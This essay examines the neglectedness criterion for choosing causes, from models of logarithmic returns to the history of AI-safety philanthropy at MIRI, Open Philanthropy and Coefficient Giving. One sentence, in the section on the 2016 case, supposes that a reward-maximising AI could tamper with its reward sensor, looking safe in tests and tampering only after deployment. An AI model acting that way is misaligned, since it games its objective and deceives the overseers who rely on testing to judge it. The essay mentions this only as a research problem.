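Here *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R*₀ is current yearly spending, *z* is total spending so far, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. For nuclear fusion he guesses a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total. These guesses give about $22 of benefit per dollar. So a field that spends billions can still be underfunded if the benefit of a solution is large enough.

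Cotton-Barratt notes that the formula has the same three parts as the framework used by GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, with *B* for scale, 1/*R*₀ for neglectedness and the rest for tractability. He had not set out to reproduce it, and takes the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. But the match depends on his assumption that we know almost nothing about how difficult a problem is, so it supports the framework only where that assumption is reasonable.

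The part about timing may not apply to existential-risk research. A fusion reactor that arrives ten years late still produces electricity for centuries, whereas a way to control dangerous AI is useless if it arrives after the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt allows for such exceptions, giving the example of breaking a cipher to read a single message. When research has a deadline, its value depends on the chance of success before then, so the table is a better guide than the fusion formula.

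In the model, tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness because it depends on the highest plausible difficulty only through a logarithm. If that difficulty were $1 quadrillion instead of $1 trillion, the 6.0 per cent in the table would fall to 3.8 per cent, so a thousandfold error changes the answer by a factor of only 1.6. The exceptions are problems that are probably impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, or certainly out of reach for now, like sending people to other stars.

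*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* develops this point, taking as its baseline a problem with a 10 per cent chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10 per cent chance. The post argues that most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than that. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be certain to be solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability.

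The post shows that if returns are logarithmic, neglected problems are rarely so intractable that a large difference in funding stops mattering. Donors can then concentrate on scale and neglectedness, which are easier to estimate. A commenter asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion, and to a large extent it does, since the post takes logarithmic returns as given.

### From one problem to a whole field

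Some problems in a research field cost less to solve than others. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. If researchers start with the cheapest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves another ten and the next $1 billion solves the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending adds the same benefit, so the benefit again follows a logarithmic curve.

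Cotton-Barratt argues that the result holds for other ways of choosing problems, including taking the best value first and working on everything at once. In one of his simulations, researchers worked in parallel on 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before. Under a logarithmic curve, the value of extra resources would halve as total spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, but in the simulation it fell by a factor of only 1.4. With 200 problems, covering a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

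The argument works only if the difficulties of a field's problems range over several orders of magnitude and aren't closely related to the benefits of solving them. It also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, in which case Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model. AI safety could be such a field if most of its value depends on finding one working method of control.

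Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from several areas. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher claimed that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources for science grow exponentially. Such resources double at regular intervals, so each doubling brings the same number of discoveries. Cotton-Barratt reports a similar pattern in the United States, where the rate of drug approvals has stayed roughly steady despite exponentially growing resources. In manufacturing, each doubling of output tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. People's quality of life seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of what they consume.

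None of this evidence is a direct test. Rescher's finding depends on which discoveries count as first-rate. Cotton-Barratt concedes that drug approvals may have stayed flat for reasons other than running out of easy targets. The manufacturing pattern fits only with extra assumptions about how firms learn, and the figures on quality of life are not about research. The examples also follow individual fields over time, whereas a donor compares different fields. Even if returns are logarithmic in both cancer and tuberculosis research, doubling the resources could be worth far more in one than in the other.

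The evidence suggests that returns diminish more slowly in young fields than in mature ones. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root of that total in new ones. With square-root returns, marginal value falls as 1/√*R*, so a field with 100 times the money has a tenth of the marginal value, rather than the hundredth that logarithmic returns imply. In the earlier comparison, another $10 million would do only about 8 times as much at $10 million already spent as at $1 billion, instead of the 70 times under the logarithmic model. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good way to measure progress. But the study of existential risk is a young field, so its advantage over crowded fields could be much smaller than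 the logarithmic model suggests.

In an established field, researchers can estimate the benefit of doubling spending from past results. Cotton-Barratt supposes that spending on medical research grows by 3 per cent a year and adds six months of healthy life per decade. Each 3 per cent increase then adds 0.6 months, and a doubling, which takes about 23 years at that rate, adds about 14 months. Nobody can make this estimate for existential risk, because nobody has observed how much past research reduced it.

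### Problems that pay off all at once

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that work on some problems yields little or no benefit until it is complete. Its examples include vaccines, cold fusion, the elimination of an infectious disease and perhaps the safe design of AI. On this view, the hard final parts must be done as well as the easy early ones, so all the necessary work is equally valuable and diminishing returns are largely irrelevant.

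In Cotton-Barratt's model, too, spending achieves nothing until it reaches *D*, but the model still gives logarithmic returns because nobody knows *D*. The objection is right when people know roughly what a solution will cost. A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses the search for a COVID-19 vaccine as an example. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent anything on finding and distributing a vaccine. But because the solution had to reach billions of people, going from $1 million to $2 million would have added no appreciable chance of success, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have added one. The commenter describes logarithmic returns as an assumption for people who know little about a problem's structure.

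Existential-risk projects differ in how well their costs can be estimated. Nobody can say within a factor of ten what it would cost to make superintelligent AI safe, so the logarithmic model is a reasonable starting point there. Planners can estimate the cost of a national stockpile of masks, so a donor to that project should use their estimate and ignore how neglected the project looks.

Returns can also rise with spending for a while. *Against neglectedness* points out that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which projects are promising. 80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more likely inside organisations. It allows that returns might increase in very small problem areas, but says that early work there also has extra value as information, since an unexplored problem may turn out to be easier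 than people thought.

A field can also be short of money or people without being short of both. In a reply beneath the essay, 80,000 Hours suggests measuring a field's effective resources as √(money × people). If funding quadruples while the number of researchers stays the same, another researcher adds twice as much to effective resources. But that researcher isn't necessarily more valuable, because if results depend on the logarithm of effective resources, they depend on ½ ln(money) + ½ ln(people), and the value of another researcher depends only on how many there already are. In that case, a field with plenty of money and few people would be a poor choice for a donor but a good one for someone choosing a career.

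### Empty fields

The formula fails when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because calculating a percentage increase from zero means dividing by zero. *Against neglectedness* treats this as a fatal flaw. In practice, 80,000 Hours avoids it by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

Cotton-Barratt's model makes a weaker case for funding empty fields. In the example where solving the problem could take anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion, the first $900,000 has no chance of solving it unless someone adds more. The next dollar is most valuable just after spending passes the $1 million minimum, not when spending is zero.

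Set-up costs cause a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, but rejected it because there were no organisations to fund. GiveWell argued in 2013 that a lack of "shovel-ready" projects doesn't prove that a cause has no room for money, since a funder may have to commit for several years before good projects appear. Coefficient Giving now says that the first dollars in a truly neglected field can go especially far, and cites its early support for the American movement to build more housing. But it is judging its own grants, and it chose the example after the movement had succeeded.

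Set-up costs matter more to small donors than to large ones. Suppose a new institute must spend $2 million before it produces any research. A donor with $500,000 should fund something else, while a foundation with $50 million can pay the cost and still spend 96 per cent of its money on research. Extreme neglect is therefore a better argument for funding by large foundations than by individuals.

### Neglected solutions in crowded problems

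A problem can receive a lot of money while its best solution receives almost none. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, another forum post, proposes counting the resources behind each solution instead. It says that hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes to research on producing food without sunlight, which could save many people from starving if prevention failed.

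The post's other example, rainforest protection, shows how easily this can go wrong. The post calls it a neglected answer to climate change that only a few organisations work on. A commenter replied that natural solutions of this kind are among the best-funded in climate philanthropy, and that conservation philanthropy may be larger than all of climate philanthropy. The post missed money classed as conservation, much as searches for "human extinction" miss research on nuclear war.

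Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, warned that an overlooked solution to a popular problem is more likely to be flawed, because more people have had reason to consider it. 80,000 Hours also has a practical reason to compare whole problems. People choosing a career need a subject that will stay useful for decades, and the best solution may change several times in that period.

Dividing a problem into smaller ones doesn't change the formula's answer if one divides everything consistently. Suppose a problem splits into ten identical parts, each with a tenth of the money. Each part has a tenth of the scale, ten times the neglectedness and the same solvability, so the product doesn't change. The answer is wrong if one combines the scale of the whole problem with the neglectedness of only a part, which is why 80,000 Hours tells readers to assess the two together.

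Bostrom compares the number of papers on human extinction with the number on dung beetles. The stakes he describes include extinction by any cause, but he counts only papers that name human extinction. A donor who relies on this comparison may multiply those stakes by that degree of neglect, and so overestimate the value of the next dollar. A consistent estimate would compare the stakes of all existential risks with all the work that reduces them, or compare the small literature on extinction as such with only the good that this kind of research can do.

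80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by people who consciously aim at the problem, and accounts for other relevant work by lowering its estimate of solvability. If other research has already tried the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem. This correction is sound in principle, but it moves the uncertainty into solvability, which is the hardest term to estimate.

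### Adding scores

Michael Dickens (2016), in *Evaluation Frameworks*, objected to ranking causes by adding up their scores for scale, neglectedness and tractability. With ordinary scores out of 10, for example, a problem that scores 10 for scale, 10 for neglectedness and 0 for tractability would total 20 and outrank one that scores 6 on each, which totals 18, even though money spent on the first would achieve nothing.

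80,000 Hours avoids this by using logarithmic scores, in which two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the totals rank problems by marginal value. On this scale, tuberculosis research's 12.5-fold advantage is worth about 2.2 points. 80,000 Hours treats gaps of 3 points or less as a close call, so its rule would not settle the choice between tuberculosis and cancer.

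The solvability scale also overrates impossible problems because it stops at 0, the score for a problem of which doubling the effort would solve 0.01 per cent. An impossible problem should score minus infinity, but on this scale it loses only a few points. If it scored the maximum of 16 for scale, and 10 for neglectedness because it received only $1 million a year, its total would be 26. By 80,000 Hours' conversion table, one extra person working on it would save about 100,000 years of healthy life every year.

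Errors in the individual scores also build up in the totals. If each score is typically wrong by one point, or a factor of about 3, and the errors are independent, the gap between two problems' totals is typically wrong by about 2.4 points, or a factor of 17. 80,000 Hours accepts that its totals are imprecise. It says the scores make some problems look 10,000 times more effective to work on than others, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

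### Estimating the next dollar directly

Dickens's broader complaint is that the framework assesses problems rather than the particular projects that donors fund. He argues that someone who knows enough about a project should estimate its marginal impact directly. When he chose a charity the previous year, he estimated what the organisation had achieved with past donations, judged how strong the evidence was and considered whether new donations would achieve as much.

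*Against neglectedness* adds that because the terms cancel, their values don't affect the answer. Dividing by any other nonzero number and then multiplying by it again would work just as well. A donor who knows all three ratios knows the good done per dollar, and one who can work that out some other way doesn't need to know how much others spend. Shulman and Thornley estimated it directly for their $400 billion package. A direct estimate also works when returns rise or stay constant.

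But the three parts may be easier to estimate than the whole. People who know a field may have some idea of what doubling the number of researchers would achieve, but no idea what an extra $1,000 would. 80,000 Hours recommends ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis where good data exist, but says it is extremely hard for political advocacy, original research and fields with no known solutions. Most existential-risk work falls into one of these groups. A donor estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety research would have to guess how much the work lowers the risk, as Shulman and Thornley did for their package.

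Another reason GiveWell started with causes was that its opinions of projects in unfamiliar fields changed sharply with each new piece of information. It also found that it could not judge a project well without knowing who else was funding the field and what they would not fund. A reply to Dickens adds that organisations change their projects, so a grant to a group in a promising field is likely to do good even if the group's first idea fails.

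Coefficient Giving now combines the two methods. It screens causes with brief investigations of the problem, the possible solutions and the other funders. Before it commits to a cause, it checks whether the field offers enough grants that meet its cost-effectiveness standard. Over the past decade it has come to give more weight to importance and somewhat less to tractability, which it found hard to predict. It will fund crowded fields when they are important enough.

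## How the criterion directed philanthropy to AI safety, 2000 to 2024

For most of its first fifteen years, research on AI risk depended on a few private patrons. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who paid for its early work. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, within a new school that the technology writer James Martin had endowed. Both institutes stayed small. The Singularity Institute had a budget of $541,080 in 2009. According to Open Philanthropy's 2015 review of the field, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford institute ran on about $1 million in 2013, which also covered its work on other subjects. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised $1.24 million in 2014. It had raised slightly more the year before, but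 only because of a single gift of about $525,000.

These donors had little evidence of what their money achieved. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the institute, said he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell answered that this was exactly his difficulty.

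### An empty field and a rejected organisation

Karnofsky had known about the Singularity Institute since 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In a post about the institute's annual conference, GiveWell (2010) gave his view that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, the month he made global catastrophic risks a priority for GiveWell Labs.

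Karnofsky did not treat neglect as a sufficient reason to fund the institute. He accepted that the stakes could be enormous, none of the large foundations he had just surveyed worked on AI risk, and the institute was one of the few groups that did. He still thought that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

Karnofsky disagreed with the institute's plan for making AI safe, which was to work out a theory of "Friendliness", meaning goals that would lead a superhuman AI to act as people want. He thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the institute's formal argument that its AI was Friendly, the chance of disaster from switching the AI on would be above 90 per cent, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

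Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, carries out the best-scoring action itself. If advanced AI could work as a tool, people could use it to study safety, and earlier theories of Friendliness might become unnecessary. He argued that the institute might even increase the danger by encouraging work on agents, though he thought it far more likely to have no effect.

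He also complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of its success, and that its staff seemed to put more effort into blog posts and rationality training than into research. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Karnofsky wrote that he would be extremely wary of funding a group this weak even if he fully accepted its mission and saw no other group with a comparable one. He also rejected the argument that the goal was important enough to justify a donation even if the chance of success was tiny. Donors who cared about existential risk could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later charitable grants, and wait for something better.

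His reasoning shows why donating to a neglected problem does not necessarily do good. When a field has little money, the next dollar can have a large effect, but that effect can be harmful. If the institute's approach did raise the risk, a donation to it would have done more harm in a field with few other groups than in one where many others diluted its influence.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or wrong for reasons the institute had never clearly explained. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the institute was going through comprehensive changes. The post was popular even among readers close to the institute. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most upvoted article ever on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky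 had founded.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky was directing large sums to the same cause. He explains the change in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, much of which concerns how he interpreted the neglect of AI safety. In 2012 he had assumed that any important topic would have a community of qualified experts, and that if those experts ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He therefore saw neglect by AI researchers as a reason against supporting the cause.

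Karnofsky began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of appearing unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. In January 2014 GiveWell Labs started a brief investigation to find out whether researchers had good reason to be confident that nobody needed to act yet, or were failing to act when action might help. By June, his guess was that they were failing to act.

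The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn the book, but it attracted a lot of praise, and he found the published criticisms unconvincing. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed with the book's central concern. A conference in early 2015, followed by an open letter calling for research on safe and beneficial AI, confirmed Karnofsky's new view. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, so a lack of expert support was weak evidence against the cause.

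Karnofsky also gave up much of his own best objection, which relied on a distinction between tools and agents. None of the book's critics in AI used this distinction, which made him think it mattered less. This inference from silence was more reasonable than the one he had made in 2012, because these critics were looking for faults in the book. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.

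One part of the new reasoning is weaker because it treats the open letter as support for the cause whatever its signatories believed. Open Philanthropy was unsure whether they really wanted research on losing control of AI. If they did, it saw a reason to take the danger more seriously. If they didn't, it took their signatures as a sign that they had not thought much about the question, and counted that as a reason for concern too.

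Open Philanthropy got better evidence by talking to researchers directly. In early 2016 it asked 35 AI researchers for interviews and got 25. About three quarters of these were with senior researchers or academics in permanent or tenure-track posts. Most interviewees had not spent significant time on the risks, and most seemed broadly supportive of the plans. A few well-known researchers who were probably highly sceptical declined to talk, so the interviews may understate the opposition. The interviews still support the view that many researchers had neglected the subject without examining and rejecting it.

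### The case in 2015 and 2016

Karnofsky set out the full case in May 2016, covering importance, neglectedness and tractability. His argument for importance starts from "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines this roughly as AI that causes a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years.

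Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argues that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe through deliberate misuse or an accident. Karnofsky thought an accident on that scale was unlikely overall, partly because people would take precautions. But he judged the possible harm to be so much greater than anything at stake in Open Philanthropy's work on American policy that it outweighed the low probability.

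It was less clear that the cause was neglected. Open Philanthropy records Karnofsky's worry that Elon Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 had ended the neglect just as Karnofsky became convinced of the cause. In 2013 and 2014 MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together had about $2.2 million a year. Musk's gift paid for a three-year programme, adding about $3.3 million a year and raising the total to about $5.6 million. On a rough calculation that assumes logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do about 40 per cent as much good as before. For the cause to remain as attractive, Karnofsky's estimate of its importance or tractability had to be about two and a half times as high.

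Demand for grants had also been high. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit near Boston that administered Musk's gift, received about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, ten times what he had given. This is better evidence of a funding gap than a count of papers or budgets because it shows that people were ready to do the work, though it doesn't show that the work was good.

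In 2016, after commissioning a survey of the AI safety field, Karnofsky still considered it highly neglected. Few dedicated organisations existed, and their staff had little contact with mainstream AI researchers, whose institutions gave them little reason to study the risks. Musk had shifted his focus to OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He acknowledged that well-funded AI laboratories might eventually pursue every useful line of safety research and make his grants redundant.

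Tractability had long been his main reservation, because he thought any technical work would be out of date by the time transformative AI arrived. A one-in-ten chance that it would arrive within 20 years weakened this objection, since methods from 2016 were more likely to be relevant on that timescale. Researchers had also described problems they could start working on at once, before anyone built a system powerful enough to be dangerous. For example, a system that learns by maximising a reward might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that measures the reward. It could look safe in tests and tamper with the sensor only after deployment, when it was more capable and had more data.

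Karnofsky added that grants could help the field grow even if the research they funded proved useless. Foundations have often built fields this way, but the argument makes failure hard to detect. Having more people work on AI risk is valuable only if some of them later reduce it, and a funder may wait decades to find out. In its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that other people might do the most important work once the danger was closer, making early efforts redundant. It replied that a mature field takes years to build and that the danger might arrive sooner than expected.

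Open Philanthropy's largest commitment was staff time. In 2016, Karnofsky saw few projects ready for funding and considered senior staff time scarcer than money, so he committed the time first. A year later, Daniel Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of the programme, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that the organisation was still spending a lot of senior staff time on the subject.

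### The main grants

Open Philanthropy began by contributing to the Future of Life Institute's competition in 2015. In 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Neglect can hardly explain this grant, because OpenAI already had rich backers and Karnofsky had listed it a year earlier among the efforts that made the cause less neglected. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than the extra money, so it was paying for influence over how a leading laboratory handled safety.

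The largest single grant was for policy research: Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. *Democratising Risk* reports that Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk had reached $196 million by 1 December 2021, an average of about $30 million a year since 2015, though some of the money went to work unrelated to existential risk. If the total includes the grants to OpenAI and the Georgetown centre, those two grants make up 43 per cent of it.

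One of the smallest grants was a better example of funding a neglected field. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a side project by students connected with Stanford, who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The project became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving chose this example after it had succeeded, and some participants would have entered the field anyway. But the same sum would have made much less difference to an established university department.

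| Date | Money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Singularity Institute | $0.54 million | One year's budget |
| 2013 | Future of Humanity Institute | about $1 million | One year's budget, all subjects |
| 2014 | MIRI | $1.24 million | One year's donations |
| 2015 | Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Three-year grant programme |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million | Three years |
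| 2019 | Open Philanthropy to the Georgetown centre | $55 million | Founding grant |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy to the future MATS | $0.25 million | First grant |
| 2015 to 2021 | Open Philanthropy, AI risk | $196 million | All grants, technical and policy |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | about $160 million | Commitments by September, all causes |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety | $46 million | One year, technical research only |

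The amounts in the table cover different things, so they can't be compared directly. The $46 million for 2024 leaves out policy work, so comparing it with the earlier average of $30 million would understate the growth. By May 2024 Open Philanthropy had made more than 240 grants in its AI programme.

The field gained another very large donor in February 2022, when the FTX Future Fund opened to give away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. By September it had committed about $160 million to work on AI, pandemics and other causes. FTX went bankrupt in November, and the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its commitments.

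The collapse shows how quickly a measure of neglect can change when a field has few donors. Suppose two donors each give $100 million a year and one disappears. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar now does twice as much good, although the problem itself has not changed. A new donor should therefore give more. But organisations that hired people in expectation of the lost grants have to dismiss them or find other money, and the formula does not account for this disruption.

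### How much neglect decided

Neglect most clearly influenced which causes Karnofsky chose to investigate. Open Philanthropy first looked into AI because the stakes seemed high and philanthropists seemed to be paying little attention. In a phone discussion that jefftk (2013) transcribed in *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, Karnofsky called crowdedness "in some ways" his favourite question, because it clearly matters and is easy to answer. He thought he was very unlikely to set aside a promising, uncrowded cause because a rough calculation about the next few thousand years favoured another.

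Neglect also affected which parts of AI he wanted to fund. In 2016 he gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality, partly because he thought they were somewhat less neglected than misuse and accidents. He expected AI's effects to be good on the whole, but he concentrated on its risks because they seemed to be the most neglected part of AI research.

But neglect doesn't explain when the money came. The field was more neglected in 2010 and 2012, when Karnofsky already believed the stakes could be enormous but recommended no donations. He began making grants after Musk's gift had more than doubled the field's resources. By then he had come to expect transformative AI sooner, found problems that researchers could work on, and stopped treating researchers' silence as a sign of hidden objections.

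By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for AI risk, compared with $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. Karnofsky chose AI because he thought it exceptionally important. Neglect does not explain why AI received more than other dangers, since the foundations that GiveWell examined in 2012 had ignored asteroids and supervolcanoes as completely as they had ignored AI.

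Personal networks also mattered, though it's hard to separate their influence from that of the arguments. Karnofsky's friends told him what their colleagues in machine learning thought. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. Muehlhauser left MIRI to become a research analyst at GiveWell. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on AI since at least 2013, was working at OpenAI by the time of the 2017 grant. Karnofsky considered these connections an advantage, because a funder who didn't know the field could easily do harm. Open Philanthropy's *Cause Selection* says the organisation delays entering some areas if it can't find the right person to lead the work. A cause with capable advocates in the funder's network therefore had a better chance of funding than an equally neglected cause without them.

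Capable AI systems explain only part of the early funding. Progress in machine learning before 2016 made Karnofsky take dangerous agents more seriously, but Open Philanthropy had given the $196 million before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Coefficient Giving recalls that the early grants felt highly speculative and that the work was limited by too few talented people and too little strategic clarity. AI was eligible for this funding because it was neglected, but Karnofsky acted because estimates of its importance and tractability had risen.

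### A field with few donors

*Democratising Risk* (2021) is the best-known criticism of this concentration. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, point out that a handful of billionaires and millionaires had paid for much of the research. Besides Musk and Open Philanthropy, they name Tallinn, who co-founded Kemp's centre, and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, who supported a $25 million AI safety programme at the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy had also given Cremer's institute more than $14 million. Some donors also hold advisory posts in the field.

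Cremer and Kemp worry that these donors favour what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines the hope that technology will transform human nature, the view that the best future contains the greatest total happiness, and a strong priority for the distant future. Under this approach, as under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological progress is an existential catastrophe, so researchers who accept the approach may overlook the simplest response to a dangerous technology, which is to ban it or stop developing it. Cremer and Kemp say these ideas appeal to the funders and closely resemble popular thinking in Silicon Valley, where several donors made their fortunes.

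The list of gifts shows where the money came from, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. Bostrom published the main ideas before the large donors began giving, and the donors may have supported people they already agreed with. Such funding would still influence the field, because researchers who share a donor's outlook can hire students and hold conferences while others leave for subjects with more money.

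Karnofsky's 2016 case contains an example of how this could happen. He thought government regulation of AI would probably be unhelpful or even harmful at that time, and he worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention and so encourage it. He was interested in funding institutions that could analyse when regulation was advisable, even if they only argued against it for the foreseeable future. Other funders might have disagreed, but there were hardly any to apply to, so his opinion could determine which policy research existed.

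Karnofsky had already considered part of the criticism, listing among his reservations the danger that his advisers and the effective altruism movement formed an "echo chamber", but he did not think it decisive. He sought out sceptics and favoured projects that would be useful under many different assumptions about AI. But Open Philanthropy had also deliberately given a few individuals great influence over its grants. Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, describes philanthropy as driven by many judgement calls, especially when a funder takes big risks in the hope of a few great successes. A committee that had to represent everyone's views might not have funded AI safety in 2015.

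Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view can still be correct, but they argue that relying on one view is dangerous when nobody knows which is right. The public seems less hostile to the cause than they might suggest, since the median American in a later survey wanted far more spending on preventing extinction. But that answer doesn't show whether people support colonising space or transforming human nature, the aims Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject.

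The neglectedness criterion tends to concentrate a field's funding in one donor, because a donor who seeks out a field that nobody else supports and gives it a lot of money will provide most of its income. This is a fair defence of the first grants, since the alternative was usually no grant at all. The defence is weaker once the field has grown and the donor could let others make some of the funding decisions.

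Cremer and Kemp recommend supporting researchers with different moral and political assumptions, and letting the public deliberate about which risks to accept. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition shared a little control over funding by having a panel of experts review the applications, but the panel could choose only among AI projects because Musk had already decided what the money was for. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would not have taken part if its own non-technical staff had needed to choose the winners.

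## Measuring whether AI safety is still neglected

In 2015, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Musk's grant programme together had about $5.6 million a year for AI safety. Philanthropists expect to give roughly 300 times as much in 2026. Whether the field is still neglected depends on whether one counts dollars or people, one year's spending or all spending to date, and absolute spending or spending relative to investment in AI. It also depends on whether one includes the safety work that AI developers and governments fund themselves.

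### Philanthropic money

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that its grants for technical AI safety had risen from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing existing grants. By September, its giving had risen dramatically. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* covers a broader group of grants that also includes security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). These grants totalled $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

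Between 2024 and 2025, the same funder's spending on AI safety either more than tripled or roughly doubled, depending on which grants one includes. These figures are commitments, which grantees may take years to spend. In 2026 Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, an average of about $23 million a year. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. One very large grant can also distort a year's total. Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), received $160 million, about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to this work in 2026.

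Only best guesses are available for philanthropy as a whole. Guesses for 11 funders add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting because a few of these funders give to each other. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from about 72 to 56 per cent, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, may give $250 million in 2026.

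| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | $46 million (2024) | $157 million (2025) | 3.4 times |
| Coefficient Giving, also security and fieldbuilding | $168 million (2024) | $351 million (2025) | 2.1 times |
| The same | $351 million (2025) | over $1 billion (2026, expected) | at least 2.8 times |
| Eleven funders, best guesses | $0.55 billion (2025) | $1.8 billion (2026, expected) | 3.3 times |

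These sums are no longer small by the standards of charity. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and an expected 2026 total near or above $1 billion. Most of that money goes to health problems that governments and other foundations also fund.

### People, developers and governments

The number of people has grown more slowly than the money. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400. Some of the increase comes from better counting, since the new dataset includes more organisations and gives higher figures for earlier years too. A commenter reasoned that if later corrections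 are as large as past ones, the true technical count is still 50 to 100 per cent higher.

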